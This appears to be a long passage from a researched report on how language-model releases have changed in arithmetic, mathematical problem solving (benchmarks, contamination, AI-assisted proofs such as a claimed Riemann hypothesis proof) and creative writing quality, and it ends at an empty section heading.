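Greater size may also solve the problem. Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Their new objective works only for multiplication, since someone has to know which intermediate numbers to reward. They also trained and tested on numbers of the same length, so the experiment doesn't show whether the objective would help with longer ones, where Dziri and colleagues' model failed.

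### Written working

Kreitner and colleagues compared eight leading models on nine tasks, using numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Some models reasoned at length, and others reasoned very little or not at all. Both groups did excellently on addition, but the models that reasoned at length did much better on multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations. Scores on these four tasks were roughly the share of the 15 digits that a model got right before its first mistake. None of the models that reasoned little or not at all scored above 60 per cent on any of the four, or about nine correct digits. Scores improved only when models could write out long working.

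That working took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for one hard calculation. Long multiplication of two 15-digit numbers involves 225 single-digit products before any adding up, so a few thousand tokens is reasonable for a method that writes out every step. But a task with a hundred such calculations would need at least half a million tokens. Kreitner and colleagues could not rule out hidden tool use by commercial models such as GPT-5, although they saw no sign of it in the visible working, so they treat those models' scores as upper limits.

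The amount of working a chatbot writes out can also change between versions without any announcement, which makes it harder to interpret a well-known report that GPT-4 had got worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6 per cent in March 2023 to 2.4 per cent in June.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that every number in the test was prime, so a model that could not tell primes from other numbers would score 100 per cent if it always answered "prime" and zero if it never did. After testing the models on numbers that were not prime, they concluded that the March version had nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version had nearly always guessed "not prime".

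The dramatic first figures were mostly a product of the test, but GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84 to 51 per cent when Chen and colleagues repeated it with both prime and composite numbers. That is hard to reconcile with the reply, since a version that always said "prime" would have scored about 50 per cent in March too. Chen and colleagues attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to write out its working when asked. If so, users did get worse answers, but the cause was at least partly a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability.

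### Tools

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run code. When it could run code, the model usually wrote a short Python script, and its accuracy stayed high even on very long sums. The remaining errors occurred when it did not run code or miscopied the result.

Kreitner and colleagues call both tools and long working "crutches", mainly because they consider them inefficient. A model that relies on a tool has to identify each calculation, set it up correctly and wait for the result, and it cannot use the number while it is still processing the text. This matters for scientific work with thousands of figures, but much less for checking an invoice, where only the total needs to be right.

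### Which setting improved most

Comparing two releases rarely shows why the newer one is better at arithmetic, because developers change the model's size, data, tokens and training together. Comparisons within a single release are more informative. Adding commas to numbers, writing out more of the working and using a code tool all raised scores while the model stayed the same or nearly the same. Much of the improvement users have seen since 2023 therefore probably comes from chatbots writing out their working or running code without being asked.

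Models have still become better at answering immediately. In *measuring no cot math time horizon*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to measure the pace of this improvement, using easy mathematics problems that models had to answer without any working. The problems test more than arithmetic. He rated each by the estimated time a competent school competitor would need, then found the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, that was 3.5 minutes, and the figure had been doubling every nine months. The human times are a weak point because Claude Opus 4.5 itself estimated them.

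A larger follow-up, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found doubling times of 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. It compares its trend with METR's for software tasks, where models may write out their reasoning and the doubling time was 182 days, about half as long. Doubling every 182 days means fourfold growth in one year and 64-fold growth in three, while taking twice as long to double means twofold and eightfold growth. The tasks differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But the two trends separated after GPT-4, and Redwood Research attributes most of the later gains in capability to written reasoning.

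Both trends fit the view that limits are temporary, since even the slower one is still rising. But a strong 2026 model could not do the nested calculations in one go, and accuracy falls steadily as numbers get longer, which fits the view that some limits are built in. For arithmetic, the two views are compatible. Models can now do longer sums without intermediate steps, but they still fail beyond a certain length, and developers have mostly dealt with this by letting the model work for longer or use a calculator.

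Testing has not kept up with the releases. Even *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) used open models from 2025 for its arithmetic problems, and none of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or its successors. The newest models may no longer fail at the same lengths. On sums of everyday size, a new release that can run code has little room to improve. If it gets one wrong, the first thing to check is whether it ran code.

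## Mathematical problem solving: whether the rise in scores reflects skill

A chatbot with a calculator still has to work out what to calculate. Since 2021, researchers have measured this ability with one benchmark after another, and the best scores have usually climbed close to the maximum within a few years. Models may have become much better at finding methods, but their training data may also have included the questions or similar material.

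| Benchmark | Early score | Later scores | Close to the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 20.6% in October 2021, for a small model trained on the problems | 82% in 2022 | 92% in March 2023 (GPT-4) |
| MATH, school competition problems | 6.9% in March 2021 | 50.3% in June 2022, 69.6% in 2023 | Over 90% in 2024 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 28 of 42 points in 2024 | 35 of 42 in 2025 | Not by 2025; the problems are new each year |
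| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level problems | About 5% in July 2025 | 48% in May 2026 | 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set |

### One problem from each level

GSM8K contains 8,500 school word problems that people wrote for the dataset. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solver multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, and divides by 16 to get six each. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) says that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem in the set.

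The 12,500 problems in MATH usually need an idea as well as a procedure. In one, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can choose. It helps to count the one pair of yellows separately from the six pairs of different colours, for a total of seven. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave six university students an hour to solve 20 of the problems without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved eight. A three-time IMO gold medallist solved 18 and missed the other two through slips in arithmetic.

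At the IMO, contestants have to prove their answers. The first problem in 2024 was to find every number α for which the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n, whatever positive whole number n is. The brackets mean rounding down. If α is 2, the sum is 2 + 4 + … + 2n, which equals n(n + 1) and is always a multiple of n. Every other even number works in the same way. The hard part is proving that nothing else does.

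FrontierMath's developers keep nearly all of its problems private. In one published sample from the levels below Tier 4, the solver has to find a polynomial p of degree 19 that meets several conditions. The main one is that the curve p(x) = p(y) must split into at least three pieces that are not all straight lines. The answer is the value of p(19). An expert might recognise a known family of polynomials whose curves split like this, and after that the work is mechanical. The solver starts with 2 and 19, multiplies the latest number by 19, subtracts the number before it, and repeats:

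2, 19, 359, 6802, …

After 18 rounds this gives the 25-digit answer. A few lines of Python would compute it instantly, but only once someone had found the right polynomial.

### What changed between the low scores and the high ones

Early models solved far more problems when they wrote out their working. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters on GSM8K. It solved 20.6 per cent of the test problems when trained to write out a solution before answering, but only 5.2 per cent when trained to give just the final answer. They also had models write 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second model, a verifier, to pick the one most likely to be right. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The models were given a calculator because they so often got the arithmetic wrong.

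Better training data also helped. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80 per cent through size alone, some 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 had, yet a model passed that mark in 2022 after training on its own worked solutions. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a model with only 1.3 billion parameters that rose from 44.6 to 68.2 per cent after training on problems GPT-3.5 wrote in the style of GSM8K. A model trained on imitations of one test may have become good at that type of problem and not much else, so this gain is weaker evidence of general skill than it appears.

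Hendrycks and colleagues found that early models were less accurate on MATH when they wrote a solution before answering. Size didn't help much either. A GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and extra mathematical training scored 6.9 per cent, while GPT-3, over 100 times larger but without that training, scored 5.2 per cent.

Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva reached 50.3 per cent. Google had trained it on about 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, and it wrote out its working. In 2023, a version of GPT-4 with further mathematical training reached 69.6 per cent. Writing out the working had made the 2021 models worse, but by then it was part of the best results, so its early failure was a poor guide to its effect on stronger models.

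GPT-4 with a code tool scored 84.3 per cent in August 2023, but that number is harder to interpret because several of the original contests ban calculators. In one of them, the AIME, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a script can sometimes try all thousand. A high score with code may then show that the model can write a short program, which isn't what the contest was meant to measure.

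Developers then began training models with checkable rewards. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI recorded 0 per cent for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and 9 per cent for o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released four weeks later. GPT-5 scored 25 per cent in August 2025. These results don't separate the tiers, so they can't be combined with the Tier 4 scores in the table. Newer models didn't always score higher, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after GPT-5 and scored 5 per cent. Epoch AI's three results for o4-mini range from 10 to 19 per cent, which suggests that how testers run a model can affect its score as much as which release they choose.

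The two Olympiad results came from different kinds of system. Google DeepMind's 2024 entry, built around a program called AlphaProof, worked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), AlphaProof trained on about 80 million statements in formal language, using reinforcement learning. While working on a problem, it also made up millions of similar ones and practised on them. The entry solved four of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 human contestants solved.

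Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 Gemini Deep Think solved five problems in ordinary language within contestants' 4.5-hour limit. It was a general reasoning model and could cite known theorems, whereas AlphaProof had to prove any theorem that Lean's library lacked. The score rose by only one problem, from 28 to 35 points, but the method changed much more.

### Fresh questions and faulty ones

Many of the MATH problems were on a public website when the benchmark appeared, so later models could easily have trained on them. The simplest way to measure the effect of such exposure is to write new problems of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, GSM1k, than on the original, with the Mistral and Phi families among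 the worst affected. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Familiarity with the problems had inflated some scores, but it explained only a small part of the rise in scores to above 90 per cent.

Changing the problems themselves lowered scores more. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple replaced the names and numbers in GSM8K problems and also added irrelevant clauses. In a problem about counting kiwis, for example, they mentioned that five of the fruit were smaller than average, and some models subtracted five. Such clauses reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent, though the preview of o1 lost much less than the weakest models. This fault differs from contamination, because a model may be able to do every step of a familiar type of problem and still be bad at deciding which facts matter. All these models date from 2024 or earlier,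 so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones.

New contests provide another check. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of marked solutions by models, allows a rough comparison between public and private problems. In 2025 contests with a single final answer, between 95.7 and 100 per cent of solutions were correct where the problems were public, compared with 92.6 per cent in Stanford's contest, whose problems were private. In contests that require proofs, models did better on private problems from the Romanian Masters of Mathematics (43.3 per cent) than on public ones from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (35.1 per cent). These contests differ in difficulty, which could hide a modest effect of familiarity. But if models had mostly been recalling published solutions, they should have done much worse on the private problems.

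Benchmarks also contain mistakes. Stanford HAI reports that 42 per cent of GSM8K questions are invalid, but this figure appears to cover only the 50 questions that a detection method found most suspicious. The chart behind it is labelled "Precision@50", which normally refers to such a subset. If so, experts confirmed faults in 21 questions, or about 2 per cent of a test with roughly 1,000. That is close to the original estimate by Cobbe and colleagues, who expected serious errors in fewer than 2 per cent.

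Errors were a bigger problem in FrontierMath. In June 2026, its developers published a second version that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all its problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. If a perfect model had lost the point on every faulty problem, it could have scored at most 58 per cent on the old version. The 48 per cent scored in May 2026 would then have been 83 per cent of the maximum. The true effect was probably smaller, because not every error changes the answer and the share of faulty problems may differ between tiers. Still, some of the jump from 48 to 97.6 per cent may have come from repairing the test.

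### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems are a stronger test, since a model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist. According to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025), OpenAI made an early claim of this kind in November 2025, when it said GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found existing solutions online that others had overlooked.

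Ten days later, the company Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124. A proof checker confirmed that the proof was correct, but the problem existed in two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one, which was about as hard as a competition question. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, explained that Erdős had left out a condition in two of his three papers on the problem, which made this version follow from a known result.

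The successes of 2026 are harder to dismiss. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that human researchers adapted the main technique within a week and used it to disprove another major conjecture. This is good evidence that the counterexample contained a useful idea, because an argument that worked by luck would be unlikely to solve a second problem.

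In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture and credited Anthropic's model Fable. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was not impressed, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. He saw a large difference between proving a theorem and finding one formula that disproves a conjecture, since machines are good at searching through many formulas. His objection is fair for that result, but it doesn't apply to the proofs that came afterwards.

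The most publicised result of September concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem* reported it as OpenAI's own claim about one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* noted that the solution was for a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that OpenAI had put its full results into Lean. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on related problems with Alpöge, had checked three results in Lean and held back a fourth until the check was finished.

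On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the total as 377, while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* gives it as 706. Quanta reports that nearly all came from a simple prompt. OpenAI warned that results it had not formalised could contain errors, so neither total is a count of verified theorems.

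The model's results included two proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had not expected to see the weaker form proved in his lifetime. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), he described the work as a combination of ideas that other people had tried separately. His description hardly counts against the model, because combining known ideas is a large part of mathematical skill.

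Then, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, developed with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. No one can read a proof that long, so its acceptance depends on how Lean checks it. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, tests each step against the rules of logic. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

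Within a day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, had run the proof through several independent checkers. In a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they said they were fully confident that the proof was correct. Lean doesn't check whether the theorem being proved is the intended one or an easier variant, which is how problem 124 had misled people. Two other tools therefore compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and they matched, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and also found no errors.

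This result therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. The joint statement covers the original hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a proof of a more general version. On the same day, he and Buckmaster announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem without an outside force, which Quanta Magazine described as a claim. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize for the Riemann proof. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December, the Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

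Neither contamination nor generous marking can explain a result like this. But the proof shows what a model did under one set of conditions. Alpöge spent about six weeks on it, used an internal version of Claude and chose the general approach, which built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his knowledge. Someone who types a hard problem into a public chatbot has neither the internal model nor Alpöge's judgement about which approach to try.

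Success rates are also missing, because companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom say how many others the models tried. A model that solves 300 of 400 open problems has a very different ability from one that solves 300 of 30,000, but the announcements could look the same. Models still fail at some problems. The day before the Riemann announcement, Quanta Magazine presented the search for elliptic curves of high rank (a measure of how plentiful a curve's fractional solutions are) as an example of AI's current limits.

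These results make it hard to argue that models only repeat solutions from their training data. They fit the view that limits are temporary, and they fit the view about checkable answers at least as well, because the best-supported successes are counterexamples that anyone can test and proofs that a program can verify. Understanding AI raised the possibility that the skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

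### When a benchmark runs out

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose by about 43 points in the ten months to May 2026 and by another 50 in the next four months. It is now 2.4 points below the maximum, so the next release can gain no more than that, however good it is.

Scores near zero have the opposite fault. When the MATH benchmark appeared, a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 3.0 per cent, or 5.6 per cent after further training, and the smallest GPT-2 model, which had extra mathematical training, scored 5.4 per cent. Scores that low barely separate models that differ enormously in size, and a forecaster who looked only at them would have concluded that models were not improving. A benchmark is therefore a useful measure of the pace of progress only in the middle of its range, which models have recently crossed in a year or two.

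The curves for successive benchmarks don't form a single continuous curve either. Solving over 90 per cent of MATH problems in 2024 didn't imply any particular score on Tier 4 a year later. The time from a benchmark's launch to near-maximum scores also varies, from 14 months for Tier 4 and roughly 17 for GSM8K to at least three years for MATH. Part of that variation comes from how hard each test's developers chose to make it.

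A list of open problems is the natural successor to Tier 4, and Epoch AI already keeps one. The Decoder reported that models had solved two of the problems on it by August 2026. Such a list has no ceiling in the usual sense, but the number of solved problems is hard to treat as a trend, since one problem may take a model an hour and another may be impossible.

### From theorems back to sums

Success at this level is a poor guide to whether a chatbot will get a simple sum right when it answers immediately. GPT-5 could solve some of FrontierMath's problems but still misaligned columns in long additions.

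Failed attempts also matter less in research than in arithmetic. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, writes thousands of candidate solutions as code and builds on the best tenth. The mathematician Kyu-Hwan Lee told Dong-A Ilbo that even if eight ideas in ten are wrong, the other two can lead to new research. A calculator that was wrong that often would be useless to an accountant. In the Riemann proof, too, Lean would have rejected any wrong step, so the finished file doesn't show how often Claude went wrong along the way.

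A high score on hard problems suggests that a model can choose the right calculation, write out long working and use code when it needs to. The best evidence of how well it answers a sum directly is a test on sums of the same length in the same setting.

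## Writing: what readers and expert judges found across releases

The exam results in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early sign that writing might improve more slowly than mathematics. The report compares GPT-4's marks with GPT-3.5's on exams including the SAT, an American university entrance test; AP exams, which cover university-level courses that pupils take at school; and the GRE, which is for applicants to graduate programmes.

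| Exam | Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus BC | 1 to 5 | 1 | 4 |
| SAT Math | 200 to 800 | 590 | 700 |
| SAT Reading and Writing | 200 to 800 | 670 | 710 |
| AP English Language | 1 to 5 | 2 | 2 |
| AP English Literature | 1 to 5 | 2 | 2 |
| GRE Writing | 0 to 6 | 4 | 4 |

With GPT-4, the calculus grade rose from the lowest possible to the second highest. Semafor's *Here's how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* pointed out at the time that the English grades and the GRE essay mark did not change.

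The essay marks are only a rough measure of writing, though. OpenAI put one sample essay in the prompt and ran each question once, and one or two contractors marked the result. AP exams have only five grades, so a somewhat better essay can easily earn the same grade. An AP English grade also counts multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't measure writing alone. In another comparison in the same report, people preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2 per cent of prompts, but they may often have chosen it because it was correct or useful rather than because it was well written.

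The SAT's Reading and Writing section is the closest of these exams to a test of sentence-level correctness. Some of its multiple-choice questions ask which version of a sentence follows the conventions of standard English. GPT-4 gained 40 points on it, against 110 in mathematics. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) gives scores of 88.75 per cent for GPT-4 and 90.91 per cent for GPT-4o. The two-point difference means very little, because GPT-4o's score is the share of practice questions it answered correctly (60 of 66), while GPT-4's is its 710 points divided by 800. But GPT-4o's result does show that a 2024 model already got nine in ten of these questions right, so later releases can't improve much on this kind of test.

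Hardly any later studies compare releases on short essays. The closest comparison is between the two law-exam trials at the University of Maryland, which showed no clear gain, but law exams are graded more on legal analysis than on prose.

### Short stories and expert judges

Fiction improved more than essays did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues reduced the plots of 12 New Yorker stories to one sentence each. They gave each sentence to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and asked for a story as long as the original. The models usually wrote too little, so the researchers asked them up to 20 times to expand a story, until it was within 200 words of the original's length. The 48 stories, including the originals, averaged about 1,400 words.

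Ten judges read the stories four at a time without knowing who or what had written them. The judges were university teachers of creative writing, literary agents, and writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree in creative writing. Three judges answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each story. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for six of the questions and the average for all 14.

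| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | The New Yorker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it coherent? | 22.2% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 91.7% |
| Is it well paced? | 8.3% | 52.8% | 61.1% | 94.4% |
| Does the ending work? | 8.3% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Does it avoid cliché? | 2.8% | 44.4% | 19.4% | 91.7% |
| Is the form original? | 2.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| Is there a meaning beneath the surface? | 2.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 88.9% |
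| All 14 questions | 8.7% | 27.9% | 30.0% | 84.7% |

A typical GPT-3.5 story passed about one of the 14 tests, and a typical GPT-4 story passed about four, although the exam table shows no improvement in writing between these two models. The improvement was large in pacing and in avoiding cliché but small in form and subtext. Each percentage for a single test is based on only 36 answers, so a gap of a few points could be chance. The judges agreed moderately on single tests and more strongly on the total number a story passed.

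The gap between the models and The New Yorker is harder to interpret. The magazine is highly selective, and the study included no stories by amateurs, so the gap can't show how GPT-4 compared with an average person who writes fiction. The repeated expansion may also have hurt the models' pacing and endings, since few people would write a story by repeatedly lengthening a finished short one.

### Poems and ordinary readers

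Readers without literary training can reach a very different verdict. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery compared poems by ChatGPT with poems by famous poets. According to eWeek, they collected five poems from each of ten English-language poets, and the readers were not experts.

In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems and guessed which were AI-generated, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the publisher Springer Nature. They did slightly worse than chance, and were more likely to think a person had written a poem when it was by ChatGPT. In the second, 696 others rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Nature Asia reports that readers who knew nothing about a poem's origin rated ChatGPT's poems higher. Readers told that a poem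 was by AI rated it lower on 13 of the qualities, whether or not that was true.

Porter and Machery suggested that ChatGPT's poems were simpler and easier to understand than the human poems, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for the incoherence of a machine. The computer scientist Ernest Davis titled his reply *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). The two views are compatible, because a banal poem can be pleasant on a first reading.

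The experiments did not compare releases, but they affect how to interpret studies that do. If ordinary readers already rated ChatGPT above famous poets, their ratings leave little room for later models to show improvement. A release that wrote more demanding poems might even be rated lower. The effect of the labels is another reason for caution, since anyone who tries a new chatbot knows that a machine wrote the text, and usually which one.

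### Training a model on one author's books

The most detailed blind comparison tested models from 2024 against trained writers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes and paid them $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words. Each excerpt had to imitate one of 50 award-winning authors, including the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux. The writers had no time limit, and their brief contained 20 samples of the author's work, a description of its style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

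GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief. The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared pairs of excerpts, one by a human and one by a model, and chose either the better-written excerpt or the one closer to the author's style. The writers never judged their own work.

In the second half of the study, the researchers trained GPT-4o further (fine-tuning). They bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to produce the passages from their descriptions. They left the passages that the test excerpts were based on out of the training, and checked that the finished models did not copy sentences from the books.

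Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look more extreme than they were. If readers choose the model's excerpt with probability p, they choose the human one with probability 1 − p, and the ratio of the two sets of odds is

[p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²

Before fine-tuning, the expert readers' odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13, which means that they chose the model's excerpt about 27 per cent of the time. The researchers report the shares after fine-tuning, but the shares before it are calculated from the odds ratios with the formula.

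| Readers | Question | Chose the model's excerpt before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA-trained | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General | Better written | 57% | 70% |

The experts had clearly preferred the human excerpts, but after the model was fine-tuned they preferred its excerpts. The change was large on style. On quality, the model's 58 per cent is a modest lead, and allowing for sampling error it could be from about 52 to 63 per cent. General readers already thought the ordinary models wrote better than the MFA writers. These readers agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance, so their average doesn't show how much their tastes varied.

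The columns are only a rough before and after, because the first covers three models and 50 authors, while the second covers GPT-4o alone and 30 authors, with only one excerpt from each fine-tuned copy. But when the researchers compared results author by author, the model's share for writing quality rose for 24 of the 30. A more basic objection is that imitation is an odd test of a writer. The MFA writers were using someone else's voice and plot, and might have done better with their own.

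### Where the limit lay

No new release came between the two columns, and the architecture stayed the same. So the architecture doesn't explain why GPT-4o's prose had fallen short of a trained writer's in passages of about a page. The setting doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle either, since the ordinary models already had 20 samples and a description of the style.

A shortage of data is also an unlikely explanation, because models fine-tuned on authors with more published text were no better, at least within the range tested. Fine-tuning mainly changed the target. An ordinary chatbot has learned to give answers that a broad range of people like, whereas each of these models learned to write the passage that one author had written. Of the limits in the earlier table, this points to the training objective, and perhaps to developers' priorities.

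It doesn't prove that preference training caused the original weakness. To show that, the researchers would have needed to test GPT-4o as it was before its preference training, and OpenAI doesn't offer that version to the public.

The researchers looked for the features that had put experts off. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, flagged 97 per cent of the ordinary models' excerpts but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the more likely Pangram rated an excerpt to be AI-generated, the less the expert readers liked it. Cliché density accounted for 16.4 per cent of that link. Together, the three features measured, including cliché density, accounted for about a quarter, so most of what the experts disliked remains unexplained.

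The result counts against half of Ted Chiang's prediction that a model filling in a writer's choices will produce either bland averages or derivative imitations. Most of these readers didn't find the fine-tuned excerpts bland. But the excerpts were deliberate imitations, and the brief had already settled what happened in the passage. The experiment shows that a model can carry out a plan in another writer's style, but it leaves open whether a model can develop a style or find a subject of its own.

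It also shows that an ordinary release can be a misleading measure of what a model could do. Fine-tuning a copy of GPT-4o and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author, before any editing. A publisher who judged the model by the standard chatbot's poor prose would have underestimated what a little extra training could achieve. Whether developers will build this into their chatbots depends partly on the law. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that training on one author's books to imitate that author should not count as fair use under American copyright law, and some developers already block requests to write in a named author's style.

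### Longer texts

A model has little chance to lose track of the plot in a 450-word excerpt. An 80,000-word novel is about 180 times as long, and its parts have to fit together. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that models could not yet write long narratives with a consistent theme and a developing plot. They call it "merely a matter of time" before models can, but their experiment offers no evidence on that point.

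A Google DeepMind writing tool suggests that models still need outside support to write long stories. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes an app that divides a story into scenes, and each scene into units of up to about ten lines. The app plans what happens in each unit and what the audience should learn and feel before a Gemini model writes the script. The team developed it with 42 writing experts, some of whom objected that such plans suit popular Western storytelling better than other traditions. The paper does not compare Gemini releases, so it shows how developers deal with weak structure but not whether that weakness is shrinking.

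How a user gives instructions also affects the quality of the writing. For *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) had six small open models write short stories from the same instructions, given either all at once or one at a time over several messages. Three people rated 50 pairs of stories without knowing how the instructions had been given. On a five-point scale, stories written from instructions given all at once scored about half a point higher for structure and for craft. The difference in originality was smaller and could have been due to chance.

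Many people develop a story with a chatbot in this piecemeal way, so their stories may have weaker structure than those produced in a test with one complete prompt. To compare two releases, a tester would need to give both the same instructions in the same order.

Long non-fiction has the least evidence. There is little beyond Lambert's experience with his textbook, because none of these studies asked readers to compare whole chapters from different releases. Good results on a page of fiction are weak evidence that a chatbot can write a chapter that defines its terms before using them and doesn't contradict itself 20 pages later.

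### Reported declines

Some users think that newer models write worse than older ones, and in one case the company that made the model agreed. At a meeting with software developers on 26 January 2026, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about complaints that GPT-5.2's prose was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied, as quoted in both Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* and Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026).

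Altman said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". He hoped later GPT-5 versions would write much better than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had promoted in February 2025 for its writing.

Futurism's *Regression to Mean* connected Altman's remarks with a wider perception that language models are reaching a plateau, but the remarks are poor evidence of one. If GPT-4.5 wrote better than the later GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.2 fell short of what was already possible in early 2025. Altman attributed this to priorities. His explanation deserves some scepticism, because a company would rather say that it neglected a skill than that it couldn't improve it.

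The verdicts on neighbouring releases also conflict. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called it clearly superior to OpenAI's earlier models at creative writing. Five months later, Altman conceded that GPT-5.2 was worse at writing than GPT-4.5. The prose may really have declined between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, or the Platformer journalist and the complaining users may have wanted different things from it. None of them compared texts blind, and Porter and Machery's labels showed how much knowing a text's origin can affect how readers judge it.

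### Stagnation or slow improvement

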